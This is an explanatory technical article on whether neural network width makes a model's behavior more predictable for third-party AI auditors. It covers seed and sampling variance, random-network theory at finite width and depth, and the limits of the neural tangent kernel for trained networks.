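# Does Network Width Make Model Behavior More Predictable for Auditors?

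## What does it mean for a network's behavior to be predictable?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Its width is the number of neurons in a layer. Since Radford Neal's work on random networks in the 1990s, mathematicians and physicists have known that such functions become easier to describe mathematically as their layers get wider, and that at infinite width some of their properties are no longer random. Commercial language models are very wide, and this width may also make it easier for auditors to judge what a particular model will do.

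Those people are auditors in a broad sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their work as a third party's use of non-public information to evaluate AI developers' systems and practices against relevant standards and to verify the developers' safety and security claims. It uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

### From random weights to a trained model

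A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth, L, is the number of layers a signal passes through. The width is written n. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the width is the length of the internal list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one).

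A program first sets a network's weights to random numbers, typically drawn from a bell curve. It then trains the network by running it on examples and computing a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are. It repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A number called the random seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same program and data produce different weights when the seed changes.

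*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can record every weight, intermediate value and loss as a network trains. It argues that the obstacle to theory is complexity rather than opacity, because the rules are explicit but their combined effect is very hard to work out.

### Four questions under one word

"Predictable" covers four separate questions, and a yes to one of them leaves the others open.

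A network's behavior is predictable in one sense if another training run would produce a model that behaves the same way. Suppose an auditor approves a model, and the developer then repeats the last stage of training with the same data but a new random seed, and releases the result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, did roughly this by fine-tuning small open models, which means training finished models further on a chosen dataset. For each pairing of model and dataset, they made five runs that differed only in the seed, and scored each resulting model by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, one seed gave 0.73 and another 0.82, a difference of about forty requests. Part of that gap may be noise in the answers, since the scores also changed when they repeated the test on a single unchanged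 model.

Thorough testing is cheaper on a small model, so a developer might offer an auditor results from a small version as evidence about the full-sized one. This has some basis, since Simon and colleagues report that within one family of designs, the final loss follows a power law in computing power, data and network size. But the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, and they caution that most large-scale statistics of a network obey no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The EU's code for general-purpose AI already gives some weight to comparisons between models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this reduces risk, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". That category is not specifically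 about size, but a developer would need the same sort of argument to use a small model as evidence about a large one.

How does this one model behave over many inputs? Here the weights stay fixed and the prompts vary. An auditor wants to know what share of real requests would draw out something dangerous, and the usual method is to sample: run a lot of prompts and count. Rare failures defeat this quickly. If one request in a million triggers the failure, 10,000 test prompts have a 99% chance of turning up nothing, and even a million have a 37% chance. A service that handles ten million such requests a day would meanwhile produce about ten failures daily. (This assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, which is generous.)

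In one sense, a model's behavior is predictable if it answers the same input the same way each time. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one, usually at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. An auditor who sends a harmful request once and gets a refusal might therefore get a different response on another try. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of four temperatures and five sampling seeds. (A sampling seed fixes the random picks and is unrelated to the seed of a training run.) An automated judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, the label changed at least once for a quarter of the requests.

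Some of those label changes come from varying the temperature. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. At temperature 1.0, the range was 13% to 24%. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), which is small by current standards. The experiment bears on how far to trust a single test, but it did not isolate the effect of width.

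Width could easily help with one of these questions and do nothing for another. Two very wide models trained from different seeds might both have a 60% chance of refusing a certain prompt. The two training runs would agree perfectly, but either model, if given the prompt twice, would refuse once and comply once 48% of the time.

A smooth trend in the loss doesn't guarantee that different runs agree, either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small language models that differed only in their seed. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 of training, the loss kept falling while the runs' predictions grew less alike.

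### Why width might help at all

The hope rests on the law of large numbers. Take a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) whose output is the average of n contributions, one per neuron:

f(x) = (1/n) × [φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φₙ(x)]

Suppose the n neurons' contributions are independent random numbers, each with standard deviation σ, meaning that they typically fall about σ away from their mean. Because the deviations are independent, they partly cancel when the contributions are averaged. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is σ²/n, so its standard deviation is σ/√n. With σ = 1, the standard deviation across random draws of the weights is 0.1 for a network of 100 neurons and 0.01 for a network of 10,000.

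In an untrained shallow network, neurons with independent random weights do not interact, so the network's distance from its infinite-width limit shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width. *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2020) starts from this result. In deep random networks, however, the leading fluctuations grow with the depth-to-width ratio L/n, according to the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021).

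Training then breaks the independence between neurons that the argument relied on. Each update changes a neuron's weights to reduce the error of the whole output, and that error depends on all the other neurons. After one step, the weights of any neuron reflect the random starting values of the rest.

Even a correlation too weak to notice in any single pair of neurons can cancel most of the benefit of width. If every pair of contributions has correlation ρ, the spread of the average is σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ). With σ = 1 and an invented correlation of 0.01, not one measured in a trained network, the spread at 100 neurons is 0.14, compared with 0.10 if the contributions were independent. At 10,000 neurons it is 0.10 instead of 0.01, and no amount of extra width will bring it below 0.10.

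However, Chen and colleagues proved that in networks with one hidden layer, under smoothness conditions, deviations from the infinite-width limit stay on the 1/√n scale at every finite training time. Their theorem concerns the limit of growing width, so it does not establish how wide a network needs to be. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) bounds the error at finite width. A width that grows as a power of the number of inputs is enough to keep the trained network close to its infinite-width counterpart until it has learned the task, provided that the function to learn is itself a small network and that moving one neuron disturbs the others little enough on average.

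Both theorems cover networks with a single hidden layer, but frontier models have many. There is also more than one way to take the infinite-width limit. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews theories of the kernel regime, where internal features barely change during training, and of the feature-learning regime, where they change substantially.

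### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Answers can be less spread out without being more accurate, so statisticians split error into bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average.

Suppose the right output for some input is 10, and four networks trained from different seeds give 11, 12, 12 and 13. Their average is 12, so the bias is 2 and the squared bias is 4. The outputs differ from their average by 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance is 0.5. The squared errors are 1, 4, 4 and 9, and their average is 4.5, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Four other networks might give 6, 9, 11 and 14. Their average is 10, so the bias is zero and all of the error comes from the variance, which is 8.5.

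If width only narrows the spread between seeds, at best it changes the first group from 11, 12, 12 and 13 to four 12s. The networks would then be perfectly predictable across training runs but still wrong. An auditor might prefer that to the second group, because testing any one of them would expose the fault in all of them. In the second group, a network trained from a lucky seed could pass the test while one from an unlucky seed goes into service.

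The same arithmetic works when the four numbers are four answers from one model to one question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, explicitly departing from the classical practice of retraining under different seeds. The model stays fixed, and the randomness comes from sampling its answers and, in some tests, from the worked examples in the prompt. The paper's main measure, error incoherence, is the share of total error that is variance. It would be 11% for the first set of numbers above and 100% for the second. Because a model can have no variance over repeated answers but a lot over seeds, a finding about variance means little unless the reader knows what varied.

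### The average network and the network at hand

An average can be taken over networks or over inputs. Much of the theory of wide networks averages over networks, describing what typically happens when the weights are drawn at random many times. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the average over inputs for one particular network, whose weights are given. Physicists call the first kind of average "annealed" and the second "quenched".

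An auditor examines one network, and an average over many networks may not describe it. Suppose a developer runs the same training recipe ten times and gets nine models that never reveal a stored password and one that reveals it on 10% of prompts. The average leak rate is 1%, which is wrong for all ten models. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* makes the same point about random networks. It calls for computing the fluctuations from one network to the next as well as the mean, because when the fluctuations are large, a single network can behave badly even though its starting weights came from a well-chosen distribution.

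Greater width might make averages over many networks informative about a single network. *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks* (Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2023) shows that at infinite width, the neurons in an untrained layer are independent and identically distributed, and that averages over random starting weights can be treated as averages over the neurons inside one network. For any quantity that converges to a fixed value in this way as width grows, a calculation about the typical network also applies to the network being audited. Whether a network leaks a password may not be such a quantity. Even where the calculation applies, someone still has to work out what the network does across its inputs.

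The auditor also can't ignore other networks entirely, because developers keep changing their systems, and each retraining replaces the weights the auditor examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an assessment made at a single point in time can quickly go out of date. The question is whether greater width makes the behavior of one particular deep, trained model easier to predict, and if so, in which of the four senses.

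## Why are wide random networks predictable, and what does depth undo?

Theorists understand wide networks best before training, when every weight is still an independent random number. Every trained model starts in this state, though nobody needs to audit it then because its outputs are noise. Random networks are also simple enough that theorists can calculate exactly what width makes predictable and how much of that predictability depth removes. Most of these calculations concern fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer.

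### How the bell curve appears

Suppose neuron j in one layer has computed a total yⱼ, and φ is the nonlinear function that it applies to this total. Neuron i in the next layer then computes

zᵢ = Wᵢ₁φ(y₁) + Wᵢ₂φ(y₂) + … + Wᵢₙφ(yₙ)

The weights W are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and variance C/n. The developer chooses the constant C, and the division by n stops the total from growing as the layer gets wider. (Many networks also add a random constant, called a bias, to each total. Biases make the formulas longer but leave the argument alone.)

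Hold the y's fixed for a moment. Then zᵢ is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers with fixed coefficients, and a sum of that kind is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its mean is zero and its variance is

S = (C/n) × [φ(y₁)² + φ(y₂)² + … + φ(yₙ)²]

Every neuron in the new layer has the same variance S. When the y's are fixed, the neurons are also independent, because each has its own weights.

The y's actually depend on the random weights of earlier layers, so S differs from one random network to the next. But S is an average over n neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a single number, K, as n grows. The distribution then becomes an ordinary Gaussian with variance K, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer. This argument has a gap, because neurons in the same layer are not quite independent at finite width. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable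 Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2023) closes the gap by proving that their dependence is weak enough for S to fluctuate on the same scale as it would if they were independent.

The argument also works for several inputs at once. For two inputs x and x′, the new ingredient is the covariance, which measures how strongly a neuron's totals on the two inputs vary together. At infinite width it follows a rule that leads from each layer to the next:

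K_next(x, x′) = C × E[φ(u)φ(v)]

E stands for an average over random draws, and u and v are Gaussian numbers whose variances and covariance come from the current layer. Setting x′ = x gives the rule for the variance. In the first layer, the covariance is C times the average product of the two inputs' matching entries.

For example, suppose φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and C = 2. Suppose also that two inputs have no overlap and are scaled so that their first-layer totals have variance 1 and covariance 0. A Gaussian number with variance 1 averages 0.399 after passing through ReLU. Since u and v are independent here, E[φ(u)φ(v)] is 0.399², or 0.159, and the covariance in the next layer is twice that, 0.318. The variances stay at 1. Two more layers raise the covariance to 0.49 and then to 0.60. Random ReLU networks therefore respond more similarly to unrelated inputs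 as they get deeper, which we can calculate without sampling any weights. Hanin shows that the remaining gap from perfect correlation eventually shrinks like one over the square of the depth.

A network's output stays random however wide the network is. Its weights have variance C/n, so their typical size is of order 1/√n, which is just large enough for the sum of n contributions to keep its spread. Dividing each contribution by n, as in a plain average, would make the spread vanish as n grew. For the same input, the outputs of two infinitely wide untrained networks with different seeds are independent draws from the same bell curve. The seeds produce different functions, but the curve's spread and the correlation between outputs on different inputs are the same for every seed.

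### Departures from the bell curve

At finite width, S still varies from one random network to another, so the distribution of outputs over random networks is a mixture of bell curves, some broader than others. This mixture has a taller peak and heavier tails than a single bell curve with the same variance.

Statisticians describe such departures with cumulants. The first cumulant of a distribution is its mean and the second is its variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth roughly how heavy the tails are. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero. If z has mean zero, then

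fourth cumulant of z = E[z⁴] − 3 × (E[z²])²

A Gaussian variable z with mean zero and variance S has E[z⁴] = 3S². Averaging over the random values of S gives a fourth cumulant of 3E[S²] − 3(E[S])², which is three times the variance of S. Because S is an average over n nearly independent neurons, its variance is of order 1/n, and so is the fourth cumulant.

The odd cumulants are all zero because flipping the sign of every weight in the last layer leaves the distribution unchanged. Hanin proves that the sixth cumulant is at most of order 1/n², the eighth at most of order 1/n³, and so on for higher even cumulants. To leading order, each cumulant in one layer depends only on cumulants of the same or lower order in the previous layer. A theorist can therefore solve for the variance first, use it to find the fourth cumulant, and work upwards without needing the whole distribution.

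For a single input, the rule for the fourth cumulant amounts to a rule for the variance of S:

Var(S_next) = T/n + χ² × Var(S) + terms of order 1/n²

T/n is the variance that a layer of n neurons adds to S, and χ measures how much a small change in S at one layer changes S at the next. In the first layer the input is fixed and Var(S) is zero. If χ equals 1, every later layer passes on the variance it received and adds about T/n, so after L layers the total is about T × L/n. This is why theorists compare depth with width. The departure from the bell curve is of order 1/n for a single layer and grows to order L/n over L layers.

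Neurons in the same layer also depend on each other because they share the same S. The totals of any two are uncorrelated, but when S is unusually large, both tend to be far from zero. Averaging over more neurons in that layer cannot remove this common factor.

### Criticality

The sum above depended on χ being 1. If each layer increases or decreases the signal by even a modest factor, the effect compounds. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies the average squared signal by C/2. With C = 2.2, the factor is 1.1, and after 96 layers the squared signal is about 9,400 times its original size. With C = 1.8, it falls to about 1/25,000 of its original size. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* derives the same exponential behavior for linear networks, which have no nonlinear function, and notes that a network's useful outputs are typically neither huge nor tiny.

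Physicists call the dividing line criticality. Hanin sets out three conditions for a critical network at infinite width. Some signal size must pass through each layer unchanged, small deviations from that size must stay about the same, and small differences between two inputs must neither grow nor fade. ReLU networks meet all three with C = 2 and no biases, and linear networks with C = 1. Networks using tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, are also critical at C = 1 without biases, although the squared signal still fades slowly, roughly as 1/(2L).

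This tuning matters in practice because, as Hanin notes, deep fully connected networks train reliably only near criticality unless they contain stabilizing parts such as the residual connections discussed below.

The critical setting shifts at finite width. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, models the distance between two inputs as a random walk through the layers and finds that the critical weight constant is larger than the infinite-width theory predicts. For tanh networks with a bias variance of 0.05, the shift is about 8/n, where n is the width, so it is 0.125 at a width of 64 but less than 0.001 at 12,288. On two small image datasets, networks of width 64 that started from the corrected setting beat those using the standard rules at their usual settings, narrowly for shallow networks and by a lot for deep ones. When the standard rules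 were tuned, the corrected setting matched or beat them.

### The ReLU case in full

For ReLU networks, the fluctuation of S has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Take C = 2, so that each weight has variance 2/n, and leave out biases. Given the value of S in one layer, each neuron's total is √S × g, where g is a Gaussian number with variance 1. ReLU only cuts off negative values, so the positive factor √S passes straight through it. The next layer therefore has

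S_next = S × (1/n) × [2φ(g₁)² + 2φ(g₂)² + … + 2φ(gₙ)²]

Each term in the brackets is zero half of the time and 2g² the other half. Since E[g²] = 1, the mean of a term is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. Since E[g⁴] = 3, the mean of its square is ½ × 4 × 3 = 6. The variance of one term is 6 − 1 = 5, so the average of n independent terms has mean 1 and variance 5/n.

So each layer multiplies S by a random factor with mean 1. The average of S never changes. But the mean of the factor's square is 1 + 5/n, and because every layer has fresh weights, its factor is independent of the earlier ones. The averages of the squares therefore multiply:

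E[S²] after L layers = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ × (starting value)²

Subtracting the square of the mean gives the relative variance of the squared signal size, (1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1. Its square root is the relative spread, the standard deviation across random networks divided by the mean.

With n = 256 and L = 4, the formula gives a relative variance of 1.0195⁴ − 1 = 0.080, or a spread of about 28%. Increasing L to 32 at the same width raises the relative variance to 0.857 and the spread to about 93%, so the difference between seeds is almost as large as the signal itself.

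| Dimensions | Width n | Layers L | L/n | Spread of squared signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and shallow | 256 | 4 | 0.016 | 28% |
| Narrow and deep | 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 93% |
| Wide and extremely deep | 12,288 | 1,536 | 0.125 | 93% |
| Those of GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 0.0078 | 20% |
| Those of DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 0.0085 | 21% |

GPT-3 is OpenAI's language model from 2020, and DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model whose weights have been public since December 2024. Their widths and depths are very different, but their ratios are close, and so are the resulting spreads. The second and third rows show the same pattern. At large width, (1 + 5/n)ᴸ is very nearly e raised to the power 5L/n, which depends on width and depth only through their ratio, so making a network 48 times wider does not reduce the spread if it also becomes 48 times deeper.

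The constant 5 is specific to ReLU networks. For linear networks it is 2, and for tanh networks at criticality Hanin obtains a relative variance of about (2/3) × L/n. With 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, the spread for tanh is about 29%, compared with 93% for ReLU. The choice of nonlinear function can therefore matter as much as a large change in width.

When L/n is not small, even the average no longer describes a typical network. The logarithm of S is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it becomes Gaussian, which makes S itself strongly skewed. For a very large ReLU network that is as deep as it is wide, Hanin's limiting formula implies that the average squared signal still equals its starting value, but only because a few networks have enormous signals. Half of all random networks have less than about 8% of that value, and only about 13% reach it.

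That formula covers ReLU and closely related activations on a single input. For other critical networks, Hanin only conjectures that each value of L/n has its own limiting distribution. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the case where depth and width grow together as largely open.

Depth also makes the start of training less predictable. The gradient is the list of numbers that determines how far and in which direction training moves each weight. For critical tanh-like networks, Hanin proves that fluctuations in the size of first-layer gradients grow with the depth-to-width ratio, L/n. If the ratio is large, some first-layer weights receive very large updates and others almost none.

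### Residual connections and repeated weights

The GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 rows are only illustrations, because both models are transformers, not fully connected ReLU networks. Transformers have residual connections, which add each block's result to its input, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights. They also use normalization, which rescales the signal to a standard size inside each block and removes much of the fluctuation in S that the formula tracks. The right value for L is also debatable, because a transformer layer contains several weight matrices in sequence.

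Residual connections can change the effect of depth. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) measured how far the outputs of linear residual networks were from their infinite-size limit on 128 inputs, varying either width or depth while holding the other at 12,288. The error from finite width fell as roughly 1/√n throughout training. Extra layers reduced the error, quickly at first, until only the error from finite width was left. In the plain ReLU network above, adding layers at a fixed width always moves the network further from its limit. The residual networks tested were linear, so the result doesn't carry over directly to transformers, but it is a good reason not to treat the 20% figure as a property of GPT-3.

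The problem is worse in some other designs, such as recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence and so don't get fresh, independent randomness each time. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) cites earlier work in which departures from the infinite-width description build up after a number of steps proportional to √n, where n is the width. In an ordinary network, this takes a number of layers proportional to n. For a width of 10,000, the scales are 100 steps and 10,000 layers.

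Theorists have begun to analyze transformers directly. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) tracks the statistics of signals through a randomly initialized transformer and derives how its initial weights should scale with width. According to the paper, this kind of theory should become more accurate as transformers grow wider and deeper.

### Correcting the limit instead of taking it

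An "effective theory" in physics is a simplified description that keeps only what matters at the scale of interest. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida with Boris Hanin, constructs one for neural networks, and it aims at trained networks as well as random ones. It begins by writing the trained function as a series around the random starting weights θ:

trained f = f + (change in θ) × f′ + ½ × (change in θ)² × f″ + …

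The terms f, f′, f″ and so on describe the untrained network, and all of them are random. At infinite width, only the first two matter. Training becomes a linear problem whose solution has an exact formula, but the features in the hidden layers keep their random starting values. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* regards this as a poor model of real deep networks, which do learn features. It therefore keeps the corrections of order 1/n, which involve f″ and the third derivative but no higher ones. The result is a nearly Gaussian distribution over trained networks in which features do change.

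The book distinguishes three regimes by the ratio of depth to width, L/n. When L/n is practically zero, the infinite-width description is adequate, but the network is not deep in any useful sense. When L/n is small but not zero, the neurons interact, and the first correction to the infinite-width description describes them accurately. When L/n is large, networks differ so much from one random draw to another that no such description works. According to the book, most useful networks are in the middle regime, and residual connections extend that regime to deeper networks.

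Roberts and Yaida defended this view in replies to a LessWrong post about the book by jylin04. They wrote that many practical networks, up to and including GPT-3, perform well at ratios of around 0.01 and at most 0.1, and that stopping at the first correction leaves an error of order (L/n)². They added that a larger ratio lets a network learn more features but also makes gradients vary more from seed to seed, so some intermediate ratio should work best. To estimate that ratio, they relied partly on a calculation from information theory and partly on indirect evidence from the shapes of networks that practitioners have found to work.

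The first correction can be inaccurate even when L/n is 0.1, because the number multiplying L/n can be large. For random ReLU networks, the first correction gives a relative variance of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while the exact formula gives about 0.65 for a wide network, so the first correction misses almost a quarter of the effect. At a ratio of 0.01, it misses only about 2%.

A commenter on the same post raised the more basic objection that the expansion is most accurate close to the infinite-width limit, where the network learns the fewest features. The network is therefore most predictable when it does the least of the learning that people worried about AI safety care about. Developers can also scale the starting weights and learning rates differently, so that features keep changing even at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida answered that networks seem to work well at small ratios anyway, and that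 their own scaling was close to common practice. But they acknowledged that many of the book's tools do not apply under the alternative scaling. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer set up training, as well as L and n, to tell whether the expansion applies.

### Sharper descriptions of random networks

Recent work has turned the 1/n corrections into explicit probability curves. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the bell curve by a polynomial whose size depends on the fourth cumulant. For a neuron with variance 1, the corrected density is

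(bell curve at x) × [1 + (fourth cumulant/24) × (x⁴ − 6x² + 3)]

In a random ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the fourth cumulant is 15/n. With 20 neurons, the resulting correction to the bell curve raises its peak by about 9%, lowers it by 16% at two standard deviations, and nearly doubles it at three. With 1,000 neurons, the change at three standard deviations is only about 2%. Nica and Ortmann tested the correction on deeper ReLU networks with 100 neurons per layer, using almost 17 million random samples for each depth. The corrected curve matched the samples better than the plain bell curve, which fit worse with every increase in depth.

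They measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. As the width n grows at a fixed depth, the bell curve's error shrinks like 1/n and the corrected curve's like 1/n². They also derive a rule for computing the corrections layer by layer, for any finite set of inputs. Because of a weakness in the expansion it is based on, however, the rule underestimates the cumulants once the depth is comparable to the width.

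Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, shows that adding more polynomial terms can reduce the error to order 1/n³, 1/n⁴ or any higher power of 1/n. Under an extra condition on the variance of the bell curve, she also proves that the error shrinks no faster than these rates. At a given width, though, more terms do not always help, because high-order polynomials swing widely and in small networks the swings outweigh the improvement. Celli needed a width of 1,000 to plot a longer version of her expansion sensibly, while the first version already worked at 20.

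Even these guarantees are weak for rare events. At a width of 12,288, 1/n is about 8 in 100,000. An approximation with an error of that order can't distinguish an event that happens once in a million random networks from one that never happens. The corrected curve is more accurate in theory, since 1/n² is about 7 in a billion, but both figures leave out constants that can grow with depth. Nica and Ortmann also found that their curve fit simulations of a linear network worst in the tails.

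### From untrained networks to the one under audit

One form of training, Bayesian inference, fits into this framework. It starts with the whole population of random networks and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Celli proves that if her approximation describes the starting population to within an error of order 1/nᵐ, it describes the reweighted population to the same order, for a fixed set of training examples. Commercial developers instead update the weights step by step, which destroys the independence between them, so S no longer changes from layer to layer by independent random factors.

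The 20% in the table is also a spread over many random networks. An auditor with access to one network's weights can run an input through it and measure the size of the signal directly. The theory estimates how different the signal would have been under another random seed, and that estimate holds only before training.

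## Does the fixed-kernel limit predict trained networks?

The independence that makes random networks easy to describe disappears at the first training step, so a theory of trained networks has to account for how the weights change. In 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that if a network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains in small steps, its entire training can be described by a standard calculation using a fixed function of two inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

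### One gradient step

Let θ be the list of all the weights and f(x) the network's output, a single number for simplicity. Suppose training uses one example, an input x′ whose correct output is y′, and the loss is ½(f(x′) − y′)². Write ∇f(x) for the list of numbers giving how fast f(x) changes as each weight changes. A gradient step then moves the weights by

change in θ = −η × (f(x′) − y′) × ∇f(x′)

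where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This also affects the output on every other input x. To a first approximation, the effect is the dot product of ∇f(x) with the change in θ (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

change in f(x) ≈ −η × (f(x′) − y′) × NTK(x, x′)

NTK(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For example, suppose the output on x′ is too low by 1, the learning rate η is 0.1, NTK(x′, x′) is 4 and NTK(x, x′) is 2. A training step on x′ then raises the output on x′ by 0.4 and on x by 0.2.

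This formula works for a network of any width if the step is small enough. Predicting thousands of steps is harder because the gradients, and therefore the kernel, change as the weights change. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for what it calls kernel behavior. Each step must change the output by about as much as the first approximation predicts, and the gradient on each input must stay about the same as before training.

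### Why the kernel stays fixed in a very wide network

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (1/√n) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

The a's and w's start as random numbers of typical size 1. (The previous section included the factor 1/√n in the random weights, but writing it separately gives the same untrained network.) The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is φ(wᵢ·x)/√n, so training changes aᵢ by an amount of order 1/√n. The w's change by similarly small amounts.

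These small movements add up because they all push the output in the direction that reduces the error. Each one changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n, or 1/n, so n of them together make a change of order 1. At a width of 10,000, the output can therefore go from wrong to right while a typical weight moves by about 1% of its size.

The part of the kernel that comes from the a's is

(1/n) × [φ(w₁·x)φ(w₁·x′) + … + φ(wₙ·x)φ(wₙ·x′)]

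This is an average over neurons, so in a very wide network it is almost the same for every seed. It also barely changes during training, because each w barely moves. The part from the w's behaves the same way. Training in which the kernel stays nearly fixed is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

With a fixed kernel and a squared-error loss, training is a linear problem with an exact solution. Let G be the table of NTK values for every pair of training inputs, and g(x) the list of NTK values between a new input x and each training input. If f₀ is the untrained network, training in small steps until the error vanishes gives

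trained f(x) = f₀(x) + g(x) · G⁻¹ × (correct outputs − f₀ on the training inputs)

This is kernel regression, which adds a weighted sum of the corrections needed on the training examples to the starting output. In the example above, with x′ as the only training input, the weight is NTK(x, x′)/NTK(x′, x′) = ½. The output on x therefore moves half as much as the output on x′ and ends at ½y′ + f₀(x) − ½f₀(x′).

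Even at infinite width, a trained network's output depends partly on the seed. Every seed gives the correct output on x′, but the outputs on x vary because f₀ differs between seeds. This spread can be calculated exactly, and a developer can remove it by subtracting the untrained network's output throughout training.

### What an auditor would gain

If real models followed this formula, an auditor who knew the architecture and the training data could calculate a model's output on any chosen input without training it. The weights in the sum would show which training examples were responsible for that output. Two very wide models of different sizes would have nearly the same kernel, so evidence from the smaller one would also apply to the larger one. The auditor could also calculate the spread between seeds, and the effect of removing a batch of training data, without retraining the model.

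The auditor would still have to find the rare prompts that trigger a failure, and the calculation would take a great deal of computation. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) typically needed about 1,200 hours of GPU time to compute a kernel for one of their architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. The number of entries in the table G grows with the square of the number of training examples, and language models train on trillions of tokens.

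### Image classifiers against their kernels

Lee and colleagues trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the kernels of their infinitely wide versions. They used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons and two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, with eight layers and 512 channels per layer. The "flattened" convolutional network fed every position separately into the final layer, while the "pooled" one first averaged over positions. The basic comparison used squared error and small learning rates, the conditions most favorable to the theory. The table gives test accuracy for networks with the scaling described above.

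| Architecture | One trained network | 64 networks averaged | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 61% | 71% | 67% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 81% | 85% | 77% |

For the fully connected design, the average output of 64 seeds was as accurate as the kernel, which suggests that a single network was less accurate mainly because of seed variance. The average and the kernel may still have misclassified different pictures. The pooled design, by far the most accurate of the three, beat its kernel even with a single network.

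Ordinary training practices widened the difference. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, combined with stopping training early, raised the flattened network's score from 61% to 76%. Large learning rates also break the match, even in wide networks. So a developer can take a network out of the kernel regime without changing its width.

Accuracy at the end of training is only indirect evidence about the kernel. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel itself while training ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on a version with 100 classes. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data) and then more slowly, at a steady rate.

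They also trained the full network up to some point, froze its kernel there and finished training with the linear approximation. Switching after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of what the initial kernel achieved. If the initial kernel governed training, the timing of the switch would have made no difference. The frozen kernel matched the fully trained network only when it came from epoch 30 to 90 of a 200-epoch run. Very low learning rates didn't make the linear approximation accurate in the first few epochs.

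Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images, and fitted a power law, (number of examples)^(−β), to the test error. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the finite network before training. With ten times as much data, the network's error therefore falls by 51%, the infinite-width kernel's by 39% and the finite network kernel's by 35%. With a hundred times as much, the network's error falls to 24% of its starting value and the infinite-width kernel's to 37%. A kernel that seems to approximate the network's error adequately on a small dataset can thus be badly wrong on a large one.

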